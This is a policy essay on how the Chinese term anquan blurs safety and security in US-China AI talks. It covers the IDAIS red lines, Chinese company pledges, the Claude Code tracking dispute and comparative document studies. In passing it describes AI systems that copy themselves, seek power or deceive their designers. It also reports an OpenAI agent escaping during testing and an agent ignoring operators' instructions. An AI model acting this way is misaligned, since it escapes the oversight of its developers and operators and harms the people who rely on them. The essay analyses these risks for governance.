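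The full argument of the Shanghai statement is harder to compare between the English and Chinese versions using only the extracts that the organizers displayed. IDAIS highlights an English sentence about AI systems that already undermine "their creators’ safety and control efforts". The Chinese extract beside it is about ensuring alignment and human control for the sake of human well-being. The English extract is a finding and the Chinese one is an aim, but this difference may only reflect which passages the website editors chose.

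### A red line without *anquan*

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines that the scientists agreed on in Beijing. They concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their designers and regulators about any of this. Neither "safety" nor "security" appears in the English wording of the five red lines.

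The first red line is the clearest example of the method. The Chinese below is a literal translation for illustration, not the text that the scientists signed.

| English | Literal Chinese | What the phrase does |
|---|---|---|
| "No AI system" | 任何人工智能系统 ("any AI system", followed by a negative) | Covers every system, with no exception for military or research use |
| "should be able to" | 都不应能够 | Rules out the ability as well as the act |
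| "copy or improve itself" | 复制或改进自身 | Names the behavior |
| "without explicit human approval and assistance" | 未经人类明确批准和协助 | Sets the condition under which it is allowed |

An interpreter can translate each part without deciding whether the danger is a safety or a security problem. The wording applies whether the system copies itself because of a design fault, an aim nobody intended, or an attacker's instructions. Signatories can also object to the copying for different reasons. An American may fear for humanity's survival, and a Chinese official for public order. Biden and Xi used a similar method in Lima when they named the decision to use nuclear weapons as one that humans must control.

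Sentences that avoid *anquan* can still change meaning in translation. If a translator left out *nenggou* (能够), "be able to", the red line would forbid a model from copying itself but permit it to have that ability. "Approval" is harder to translate. *Pizhun*, the word used at Ditchley, usually means approval that an authority grants to an applicant, whereas *tongyi* (同意), "consent", could come from any engineer. Chinese and English readers may therefore have different ideas about who is in charge.

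The scientists also extended the red line to any system that creates new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Without this extension, a model could build a slightly different successor that might not count as a copy.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and leading researchers, and provides some evidence that experts in both countries already worry about the same behaviors. The Chinese statements include TC260's warning, later dropped from the chatbot standard, about models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". The same document also contained the rules on political content. A debate about what AI *anquan* covers would have to address both the warning and those rules, while a red line on self-copying would only have to address the warning.

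Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not search systematically, so their collection cannot show how common the concern is. It does show that both languages had vocabulary for particular behaviors.

Red lines are also a practical subject for unofficial talks, because experts can discuss them without revealing sensitive information. A scientist can agree that no model should copy itself, for example, and need not disclose whether any model in their own country can do so. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) looks for topics that meet this condition and recommends red lines as one of them.

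A summary can reduce a list of specific behaviors to one familiar category. Huanqiu described the Beijing statement as an appeal to restrain AI so that people would not misuse it. The statement does cover misuse, but its red lines on self-copying, power seeking and deception concern what an AI system might do by itself. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) makes this distinction explicit, applying red lines to both harmful uses by people and harmful behavior by autonomous systems.

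### Thresholds, verification and who decides

The Beijing sentence requires both human approval and human assistance when an AI system improves itself. If a company tells an AI agent to train a better version of itself overnight, and nobody touches the computers until morning, the company has approved the improvement but hardly assisted. On a strict reading, the agent has crossed the red line. The company would probably reply, based on the same English wording, that providing the computers was assistance enough.

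The other four red lines depend more openly on judgment. An AI system must not "unduly" increase its power or "substantially" improve someone's ability to design weapons. Cyberattacks count if they cause "serious" losses, and deception counts if the system does it "consistently". A translator also has to interpret some of these words. "Unduly" could become either "improperly" or "excessively" in Chinese, and the two differ because a system might gain a great deal of influence by proper means.

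In Beijing the scientists wrote that experts still had to make the red lines testable, and should do so before a model came close to crossing one. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI describes the next meeting as an attempt to work out how to prevent breaches.

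In Venice, the signatories responded by adding early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A model under the threshold would need only limited tests, while one above it would need the safety case and continued monitoring after its release. This is sensible because regulators could not examine every model closely. But the signatories gave no number or test for any threshold, and acknowledged that scientists needed more agreement on the risks and the red lines.

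Verification is harder between rivals. An inspector who tests whether a model can copy itself also learns how capable it is, the kind of disclosure Guest and Williams wanted unofficial talks to avoid. The Venice signatories proposed research into verification methods that protect secrets, funded by many governments and philanthropists so that no single country controlled it. They mentioned independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The chip mechanisms would be politically awkward as long as Beijing sees Washington's chip policy as an attempt to hold China back.

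The statements also differ over who decides. At Ditchley, the signatories left the decision to the regulator. In Beijing, they wanted national regulators to adopt globally aligned rules, and an international audit to determine whether a country's rules were good enough for its companies to sell abroad. In Venice, they gave the first decision to domestic authorities, with independent experts approving the safety case in some countries and an international body helping to coordinate. Chinese and American officials could both endorse the red line on self-copying and still disagree for years about that international body.

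None of the signatories can commit a government. They reply, in part, that they take the statements to people who can. After the Beijing meeting they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to company heads including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the organizers did not name them, and enthusiasm is easy to express at a private meeting.

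In Beijing, the signatories also recalled that scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. In Venice, they recalled that trusted verification methods had let hostile states make specific agreements. These examples suggest that rivals can agree, but the Cold War agreements took effect because governments signed them.

Any influence on Chinese policy is hard to isolate. Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260 listed AI that copies itself and seeks control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but the committee had already used its own wording about self-replication for chatbots. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association and presents the association as pivotal for the country's governance of advanced AI. Institutions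 of this kind give scientists a more regular route to officials than a statement every year or so.

### Who attends and what *anquan* means to them

Scientists are a minority in many other unofficial talks. Xu Yanzi and Sun Chenghao complain in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals. They argue that this narrows the discussion to geopolitics and national security, at the expense of technical questions and other parts of AI safety. Sun works at Tsinghua CISS, one of the institutions that organize such talks.

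The argument is especially strong in Chinese, because the meaning of *anquan* depends partly on who is in the room. A retired colonel and a computer scientist who are both invited to discuss AI and *anquan* may prepare for different meetings. If nearly all the participants are colonels, they will assume that the subject is national security. Computer scientists may agree on "AI *anquan*" without noticing that the officials they want to persuade give it a wider meaning. This is an inference from the word's range of meanings. The meetings are private, and nobody has compared transcripts to test it.

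Xu and Sun expected scientists to depoliticize the talks through joint work on tests and on problems such as algorithmic bias and deepfakes. They also thought academics would be less alarmist about existential risks. The Beijing signatories hardly fit that description. Three months earlier, they had warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". Inviting scientists may therefore shift a dialogue away from national security without making it calmer.

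Who attends a dialogue does not fully determine its subject. In Munich in February 2026, Tsinghua CISS discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors with Brookings and also with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization, according to its *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026). Two months later, the IDAIS scientists chose much the same subject in London.

The two groups approached misuse differently. The Tsinghua scholars presented it as a threat to international peace and security, and asked what states could do at home and together. The London signatories recommended technical measures, for instance that developers filter dangerous biological knowledge out of a model's training data. They also wanted governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. But they too warned of risks to national security, and said the United States and China in particular had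 a responsibility to coordinate.

Bessent also wanted the new official talks to address misuse by non-state actors. Negotiators might not be able to reuse the London statement as it is, though, because its English and Chinese footnotes define those actors differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the "intent and capacity" to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote covers groups or individuals "without government authorization" (未经政府授权), whose motives may include ideology or money. A private hacking company that a government has secretly hired fits the English definition but not the Chinese one.

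## Cases of crossed meaning and their causes

Differences like the one between the London footnotes show how a misunderstanding could happen. For example, an American might describe a model that escapes its developers' control, and a Chinese official might take this as a remark about state security. To establish that a misunderstanding did happen, a historian would need evidence of what the speaker meant and what the listener understood. No published account by a participant in the official talks appears to describe one.

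### The evidence for each case

Participants' recollections are the most direct evidence of misunderstandings, though people remember selectively. Paired texts show exactly how the wording differs, but not whether anyone misread it. Commentators who were not present can only infer what the two sides meant.

| Case | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 2024: Americans raise runaway AI and Chinese officials turn to export controls | Participants' accounts (anonymous) | Different priorities; no attendee mentions a misheard word |
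| Track II terminology group, 2023: experts agree that AI risks need managing but not which ones | Participant's account | Uncertainty within both teams |
| TC260's Framework, 2024: disrupted chip supply appears among "safety" risks | Paired texts | A possible source of confusion |
| Two definitions of loss of control, published in 2026 | Paired texts | A difference in scope |
| Xiao Qian's article on the new dialogue, 2026 | Paired texts | Three English phrases become one in Chinese |
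| Chinese companies' pledge on AI *anquan*, 2024 | Commentators' inferences | Two competing readings by Western analysts |
| "Backdoor" in an American coding tool, 2026 | Public statements by both sides | A dispute about security, with no crossed meaning |
| An AI failure mistaken for an attack | A warning | No actual case yet |

Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the Track II dialogue, came closest to reporting a misunderstanding. She said at the Brookings webinar that the games had shown where the teams disagreed and where "we misperceive each other". She gave no example, so the misperceptions could have been about the meaning of a word or about something else, such as a weapon or a motive.

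Xiao's article is a recent example of a distinction lost in translation. It appeared in Foreign Policy on 31 August 2026, and Tsinghua CISS republished it with a Chinese translation "for reference only". Xiao uses "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI safety and security" in English, and all three become *rengong zhineng anquan* in Chinese. Xiao writes that the two countries are converging on the importance of "AI safety and security", while distrust is spreading into "AI security", so an English reader can see that the distrust affects only part of the subject. In Chinese, the agreement and the distrust concern the same thing, which makes the two statements harder to reconcile.

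The translation also changes the scope of a proposed agenda. Xiao's first category of risk is "misuse by nonstate actors" in English but the broader "misuse of AI technology" (人工智能技术的滥用) in Chinese. The American complaint in Geneva was about misuse by the Chinese state, which would fit the Chinese category but not the English one. Xiao also wants the governments to have a way to communicate about "major AI safety incidents". The Chinese phrase, 重大人工智能安全事件, could equally mean major AI security incidents, so a Chinese official might expect reports of stolen models as well as malfunctions. Nobody has reported that a reader of the article was misled.

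### The pledge by Chinese AI companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the *Rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo* (人工智能安全承诺), a voluntary pledge on AI *anquan*. Analysts have since disagreed about what the companies promised. The English text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), uses "safety" in its title and often "safety and security" in the body. The alliance is an industry group guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, which the English list calls "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name.

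The pledge has six parts. The companies promise to:

- set up teams responsible for AI safety and security;
- test models before release, using "red teams" of testers who try to make them misbehave;
- protect data, including against attackers who poison training data;
- look for weaknesses in their infrastructure;
- tell the public what their models can and cannot do;
- research the risks of new applications.

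Lin and colleagues would class the promises on data and infrastructure mainly as security. The testing promise is closer to safety, since it focuses on how reliably large models understand, reason and make decisions in fields such as medicine, finance and law. In the part on research, the English text lists bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" among "security risks", although most English-speaking researchers would call them safety problems. The pledge does not mention catastrophes, weapons or political content.

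#### Singer's case for convergence

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer found similar promises on testing, transparency and internal organization, and some identical language. He concluded that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly, and that leading developers in both countries had reached "a surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards.

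Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the existing pledge in Seoul, although the organizers had approached others. Singer thought the companies would write their own because the Chinese government often launches a domestic version of a foreign idea before joining the international effort. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's AI Safety Summit. He also thought the Chinese pledge might lead to binding rules, because the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 had laid the groundwork for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

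AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* similarly finds that the Chinese commitments "largely mirror global industry promises".

The Seoul signatories promised to define red lines for severe risks and to plan what they would do if a model crossed them. The Chinese companies did not, which Singer acknowledges is an important difference. He suggests that the Chinese government wanted to encourage AI businesses and avoid appearing to overregulate them. Another possibility is that the drafters were mainly thinking of ordinary failures and attacks.

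Singer also describes both sets of companies as promising red-teaming "to identify severe threats", but the English text of the Chinese pledge does not give this as a purpose of red-teaming. He does not discuss political content either, although Chinese companies must satisfy the internet regulator about it before they can launch a chatbot.

#### Colville's case for political security

Alex Colville of China Media Project disputed Singer's reading later in 2025. He interprets the pledge through the national chatbot standard that took effect that November, which includes tests for violations of "core socialist values". The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed. Ten of the 17 had given input on it or its companion standards. The standard also includes red-teaming, which the pledge promises. Colville concludes that these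 rules are probably a fair guide to how China primarily understands "AI safety and security" in the pledge.

Colville also tested the companies' products. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, but its chatbot replied to a question about Taiwan that "there is no such thing as a ‘democratization process’" there. Colville considers this kind of control a danger in itself, because some researchers consider AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information a catastrophic risk. The same answer could therefore pass a Chinese *anquan* test and be seen in the West as evidence of an AI risk.

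Colville's argument uses standards on forbidden content to interpret a separate voluntary pledge. A company can help draft such a standard and mean something else by the pledge, and seven of the signatories gave no input on the standards. The pledge's promises on poisoned data, infrastructure and medical reliability have no obvious connection to politics. It is also unclear why the companies needed a voluntary pledge, or why its wording resembles the Seoul text, if they were promising only the political controls that regulators already required. Colville does accept that companies have their own internal benchmarks.

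Colville slightly overstates Singer's claim. Singer wrote of a "strong similarity" between the two sets of commitments, and Colville applied the phrase to how the two countries' AI communities think. But Singer also wrote of a consensus among developers, so it was reasonable to ask what they agreed on.

Similar procedures can serve different purposes. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The raters can reward respect for freedom and equality, or loyalty to Party ideology. Singer's comparison shows that the companies promised similar procedures, but it does not show that they will apply the same values. RAND's commentary also uses the English terms loosely, with "AI security" in the title and mostly "AI safety"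 in the text.

#### The revised pledge in two languages

The revised *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), came out at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Each paragraph appears in Chinese and English, which makes the translation easy to check. The association's Chinese name, literally "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network", puts development first.

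| Chinese | Literal meaning | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全团队 | *Anquan* teams | "security and safety teams" |
| 安全性和可靠性测试 | Tests of *anquan* and reliability | "safety and reliability evaluations" |
| 基础设施安全 | Infrastructure *anquan* | "infrastructure security" |
| 安全治理国际合作 | International cooperation on *anquan* governance | "international cooperation on AI safety, security and governance" |
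| 社会信任 | Society's trust | "the trust of the international community" |

The translators rendered *anquan* as safety, security or both, depending on the sentence. In the row on cooperation, they turned one subject, the governance of *anquan*, into three. Both Chinese titles of the companies' pledge use only *anquan*, but the English title changed from "Safety Commitments" to "Security and Safety Commitments", so someone who saw only the English might conclude that the companies had added security to a safety pledge.

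The last row does not involve *anquan*, but it bears on the dispute. The Chinese text presents the companies' commitments as a way to gain society's trust, whereas the English version refers to the trust of the international community. The translators evidently had foreign readers in mind. Singer's evidence should therefore be treated with some caution, since part of the resemblance to foreign pledges may come from the translation. However, the promises themselves are similar to the foreign ones in both languages.

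CnAISDA also changed some of the pledge's substance. It dropped the reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and added a promise to assess *lanyong*, or deliberate misuse, in frontier fields and high-risk situations. It also added a section on sharing experience with other countries. These additions bring the pledge closer to the Western ones, as Singer hoped, but it still has no red lines and doesn't mention political content.

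Singer offers better evidence of what the companies wrote, and Colville of what their regulator requires. The same company could test for forbidden content because it has to, test for dangerous capabilities because it wants customers abroad, and call both *anquan* testing. CAICT, the government institute that led work on the revised pledge, plans to follow it with disclosures and testing. If companies publish which tests they ran, readers can see how much attention each kind of risk gets.

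### The "backdoor" in Claude Code

A Chinese warning about an American AI product in July 2026 could look like a case of China mistaking a fault for an attack. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), a platform affiliated with the industry ministry, warned users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. A backdoor usually means a hidden way around a program's protections. NVDB warned that the tool could send users' locations and identifying information to Anthropic without their consent.

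*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed a week earlier that it used hidden code in Claude Code to track users' locations. The company wanted to stop illicit distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. NVDB warned about versions from April to late June and told users to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the code. Anthropic replied that people in China were never authorized to use the product.

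Both sides argued in terms of security. *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended the tracking as a security necessity. Anthropic was protecting its model from being copied, while the Chinese database's warning was meant to protect users' data from Anthropic. The dispute did not involve a malfunction or misalignment that either side could misinterpret, and better translation would not have settled whether Anthropic was entitled to track people.

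Xiao's Foreign Policy account of the episode differs from the news reports in some details. The official warning concerned the coding tool, but Xiao writes of a "backdoor vulnerability" in Claude, and the Chinese version of the article places it in the Claude model. Xiao also writes that the finding prompted Alibaba to ban Claude internally, but CBS News reports that Alibaba had told its staff about the ban the week before the warning, after specialist media had raised the allegations. The Chinese version also names a different vulnerability database, CNNVD.

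The phrase "backdoor vulnerability" is confusing because a vulnerability is usually an unintended weakness, while a backdoor is often installed deliberately. A reader who knew only the phrase could not tell whether Anthropic had made a mistake.

Chinese notices about AI can distinguish accidents from attacks. Huanqiu carries a notice warning industrial companies that OpenClaw, another AI agent, could ignore an operator's legitimate instructions, damage equipment and cause a "production safety accident" (安全生产事故). The notice separately warns that attackers could exploit the agent's more than 80 known "security vulnerabilities" (安全漏洞). Both expressions contain *anquan*, but the words around it make the meaning clear. Under information leaks, it lists both theft through malicious plug-ins and cases where the agent misunderstands an instruction and publishes secret data by itself.

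Xiao (2026) warned in May, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent" as AI becomes more autonomous and harder to understand. In the August article, Xiao added that a government might have little time or information to tell a failure from an attack. These concerns are reasonable, but Xiao does not cite a past case in which China or the United States mistook a failure for an attack.

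Such a mistake could also happen without translation. A government that found a foreign AI agent in a power company's network would first look at what the agent had done and who seemed to control it. Translation would matter once officials called the other country. If the caller described an *anquan* incident, the interpreter would have to decide whether this meant an accident or an attack, perhaps before either government knew which it was.

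Xiao also mentions an incident that people treated as a failure. During testing, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, helped contain it. The agent had not entered a Chinese network, so the incident is weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted if it had.

### What two comparisons of documents found

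Two research teams have compared what Americans and Chinese write about AI risk. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues studied government and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). Wasil and Durgin made a smaller and less systematic collection of statements, which also provided evidence of shared concern about AI that copies itself.

| | Siddiqui and colleagues | Wasil and Durgin |
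|---|---|---|
| Chinese material | 30 documents, 241 quotations | 12 quotations |
| American material | 14 documents, 189 quotations | 7 quotations |
| Joint statements | Excluded | 8 quotations |
| Selection | Mainly national policies and company papers from 2023 onward | Statements acknowledging extreme risks, found partly by keyword |
| Translation | Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals | Existing English translations where available, otherwise one author's own |
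| English name for TC260's chatbot requirements | "Safety Requirements" | "Security Requirements" |

The two names in the last row refer to the same document. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided relying on translators for their analysis but still had to choose an English word when they wrote it up.

The researchers sorted passages into categories of risk and ways of governing AI, then rated how far the two countries' documents agreed. Agreement was strong on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how systems work. It was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, robustness, explainability and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. Two researchers rated each case independently and discussed their differences, but the team did not formally measure how consistently its members had sorted the passages.

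The risk categories may have hidden the largest difference. They came mostly from a taxonomy developed at Georgetown University, and none of the eight risks compared is political content. Siddiqui and colleagues note in their discussion that Chinese tests focus more on politically sensitive material and less on capabilities relevant to national security, but the ratings alone show disagreement on privacy and none on politics.

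Although Wasil and Durgin were searching for extreme risks, two of their seven Chinese quotations on safety and security concern political content, specifically "unhealthy" information and violations of socialist values. Both come from TC260's chatbot requirements.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the two countries treat chemical risks differently. In a set of tests, CAICT placed hazardous chemicals under content security, near gambling and pornography, though it later renamed the category. American policy focused on how much an AI system would add to someone's ability to make a weapon, compared with what they could already find online. Chinese and American officials could therefore misunderstand each other without any mistranslation. Both could truthfully report that their models had passed a test on dangerous chemicals, although the Chinese test had checked for prohibited text and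 the American test had measured practical help to a weapon maker.

Both comparisons are becoming dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, and much of their American material came from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump later rescinded. They also note that Trump's administration avoided the word "safety".

### Whether the word misleads people

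If *anquan* causes much of the trouble, misunderstandings should be common where people use it and rarer where they use more specific words. Participants would probably also remember arguments that ended once someone explained what they had meant.

The paired texts fit the first prediction. Xiao's article, TC260's Framework and the revised company pledge each contain either an English distinction that is lost in Chinese or a repeated Chinese word that looks like two distinct terms in English. The Geneva talks do not fit, because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things even though the Chinese government avoided *anquan* when describing the subject of the talks.

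The company pledge is only partly a case of crossed meaning. *Anquan* is broad enough to allow both readings, but neither Singer nor Colville seems to have been misled by it. Colville opens by observing that the terms are vague around the world. The two analysts disagree about which evidence best explains the pledge. A separate word for security would not settle that, because "safety" could still cover both political tests and tests for dangerous capabilities.

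The Chinese and American definitions of loss of control differ even though experts had time to write them carefully. The broad Chinese word *shikong* contributed to the difference, but Li also chose to include terrorists who learn about weapons. Even if his definition were translated perfectly, the American one would still be narrower.

No known participant account describes an argument that ended when someone explained *anquan*. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the word causes misunderstandings, since the meetings are private and participants can't report misunderstandings they never noticed.

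### Whether the two sides want different things

A second explanation is that the governments understand each other well enough but disagree about what to do. If so, each would likely raise its own priorities whatever the agenda is called, and they would likely agree where their interests coincide. Clearer definitions would probably not bring them much closer.

A difference in aims fits the Geneva talks better than a misunderstanding does. As Singer and others describe it, the Americans came to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted relief from export controls. Different aims also fit the dispute over Claude Code, where a company wanted to protect its model and a regulator wanted to protect users. In Lima, both presidents shared the aim of keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and they found wording that worked in both languages.

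American reluctance can also come from an accurate understanding of AI safety. A RAND commentary warns that safety research may make Chinese AI more capable. For example, a test of whether a model can help hackers could also be used to train a model to hack. The commentary compares safety research with permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental or rogue launches. But American policymakers worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had the technology. An official with similar worries about AI might understand exactly what a Chinese scientist meant by safety and still refuse to help.

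The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any disagreement after the event. Commentators often infer a government's aim from its statements, then use that aim to explain the same statements. The account of Geneva partly avoids this problem, because American officials had stated their priorities before the meeting and Chinese experts had expressed theirs to Geopolitechs.

Different aims also don't explain ordinary translation errors, such as the figures in the London statement, or disagreements about what AI will be able to do. When the moderator of the Brookings webinar suggested that Chinese experts were more skeptical about artificial general intelligence, Dong Ting replied that many of them doubted that large language models were the only way to build it, and that Chinese start-ups needed to make money quickly. Dong also saw a philosophical difference, because the Chinese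 tradition treats intelligence as something people keep improving through experience and never complete. Someone who thinks artificial general intelligence is far away may find talk of losing control of it abstract, even if they share the speaker's aims and understand every word.

### Whether vagueness helps talks start

Diplomats may also have reasons to leave a word unclear. If vagueness helps them reach agreement, governments should find it easier to announce talks under a broad title than to agree on definitions, but the difficulties should return when they have to carry out what they agreed.

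The catch-all item in China's announcement of the Geneva talks and the reference to AI "risks and benefits" after the September 2026 summit both fit this pattern. The channel for AI incidents does too, since the governments announced it without publicly defining an incident. In Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison, both governments support international cooperation on AI, but in such broad terms that it is unclear whether they mean the same thing.

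These cases show that vague wording and new talks often occur together, but not that the governments needed the vagueness, because nobody knows whether either would have refused a more precise agenda. In Lima, the presidents reached their clearest agreement by being specific, though they could do so partly because they already agreed.

Vagueness also has drawbacks. A broad title may have made it easier to hold the Geneva meeting, but it did not prepare the delegations for the same discussion. Ryan Hass, who blamed poor preparation for the failure in Geneva, said on the Brookings podcast that both governments needed "aligned agendas, aligned expectations" before they met. According to Xiao, Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new dialogue by late August 2026, which left Americans to shape many of the proposed topics.

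Lu Chuanying thinks common ground is easier to find on AI safety because it is more technical, which suggests starting with a narrower subject instead. The document comparison partly supports this view, since reliability was one of the two risks on which the countries agreed most. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly recommend holding technical talks on standards for commercial products and leaving national security to the governments' own dialogue.

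But technical subjects are not always easier for governments. RAND considers them riskier than subjects such as incident reporting, because technical details could help a competitor. It notes that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting as of January 2025, so Americans might learn from Chinese experience. Xiao likewise sees the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse as "less technical than political".

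Lu also made his argument in English, where he could say "safety" without meaning security. In Chinese, he would probably have to say *anquan* and then explain that he meant AI systems that work as intended and stay under human control.
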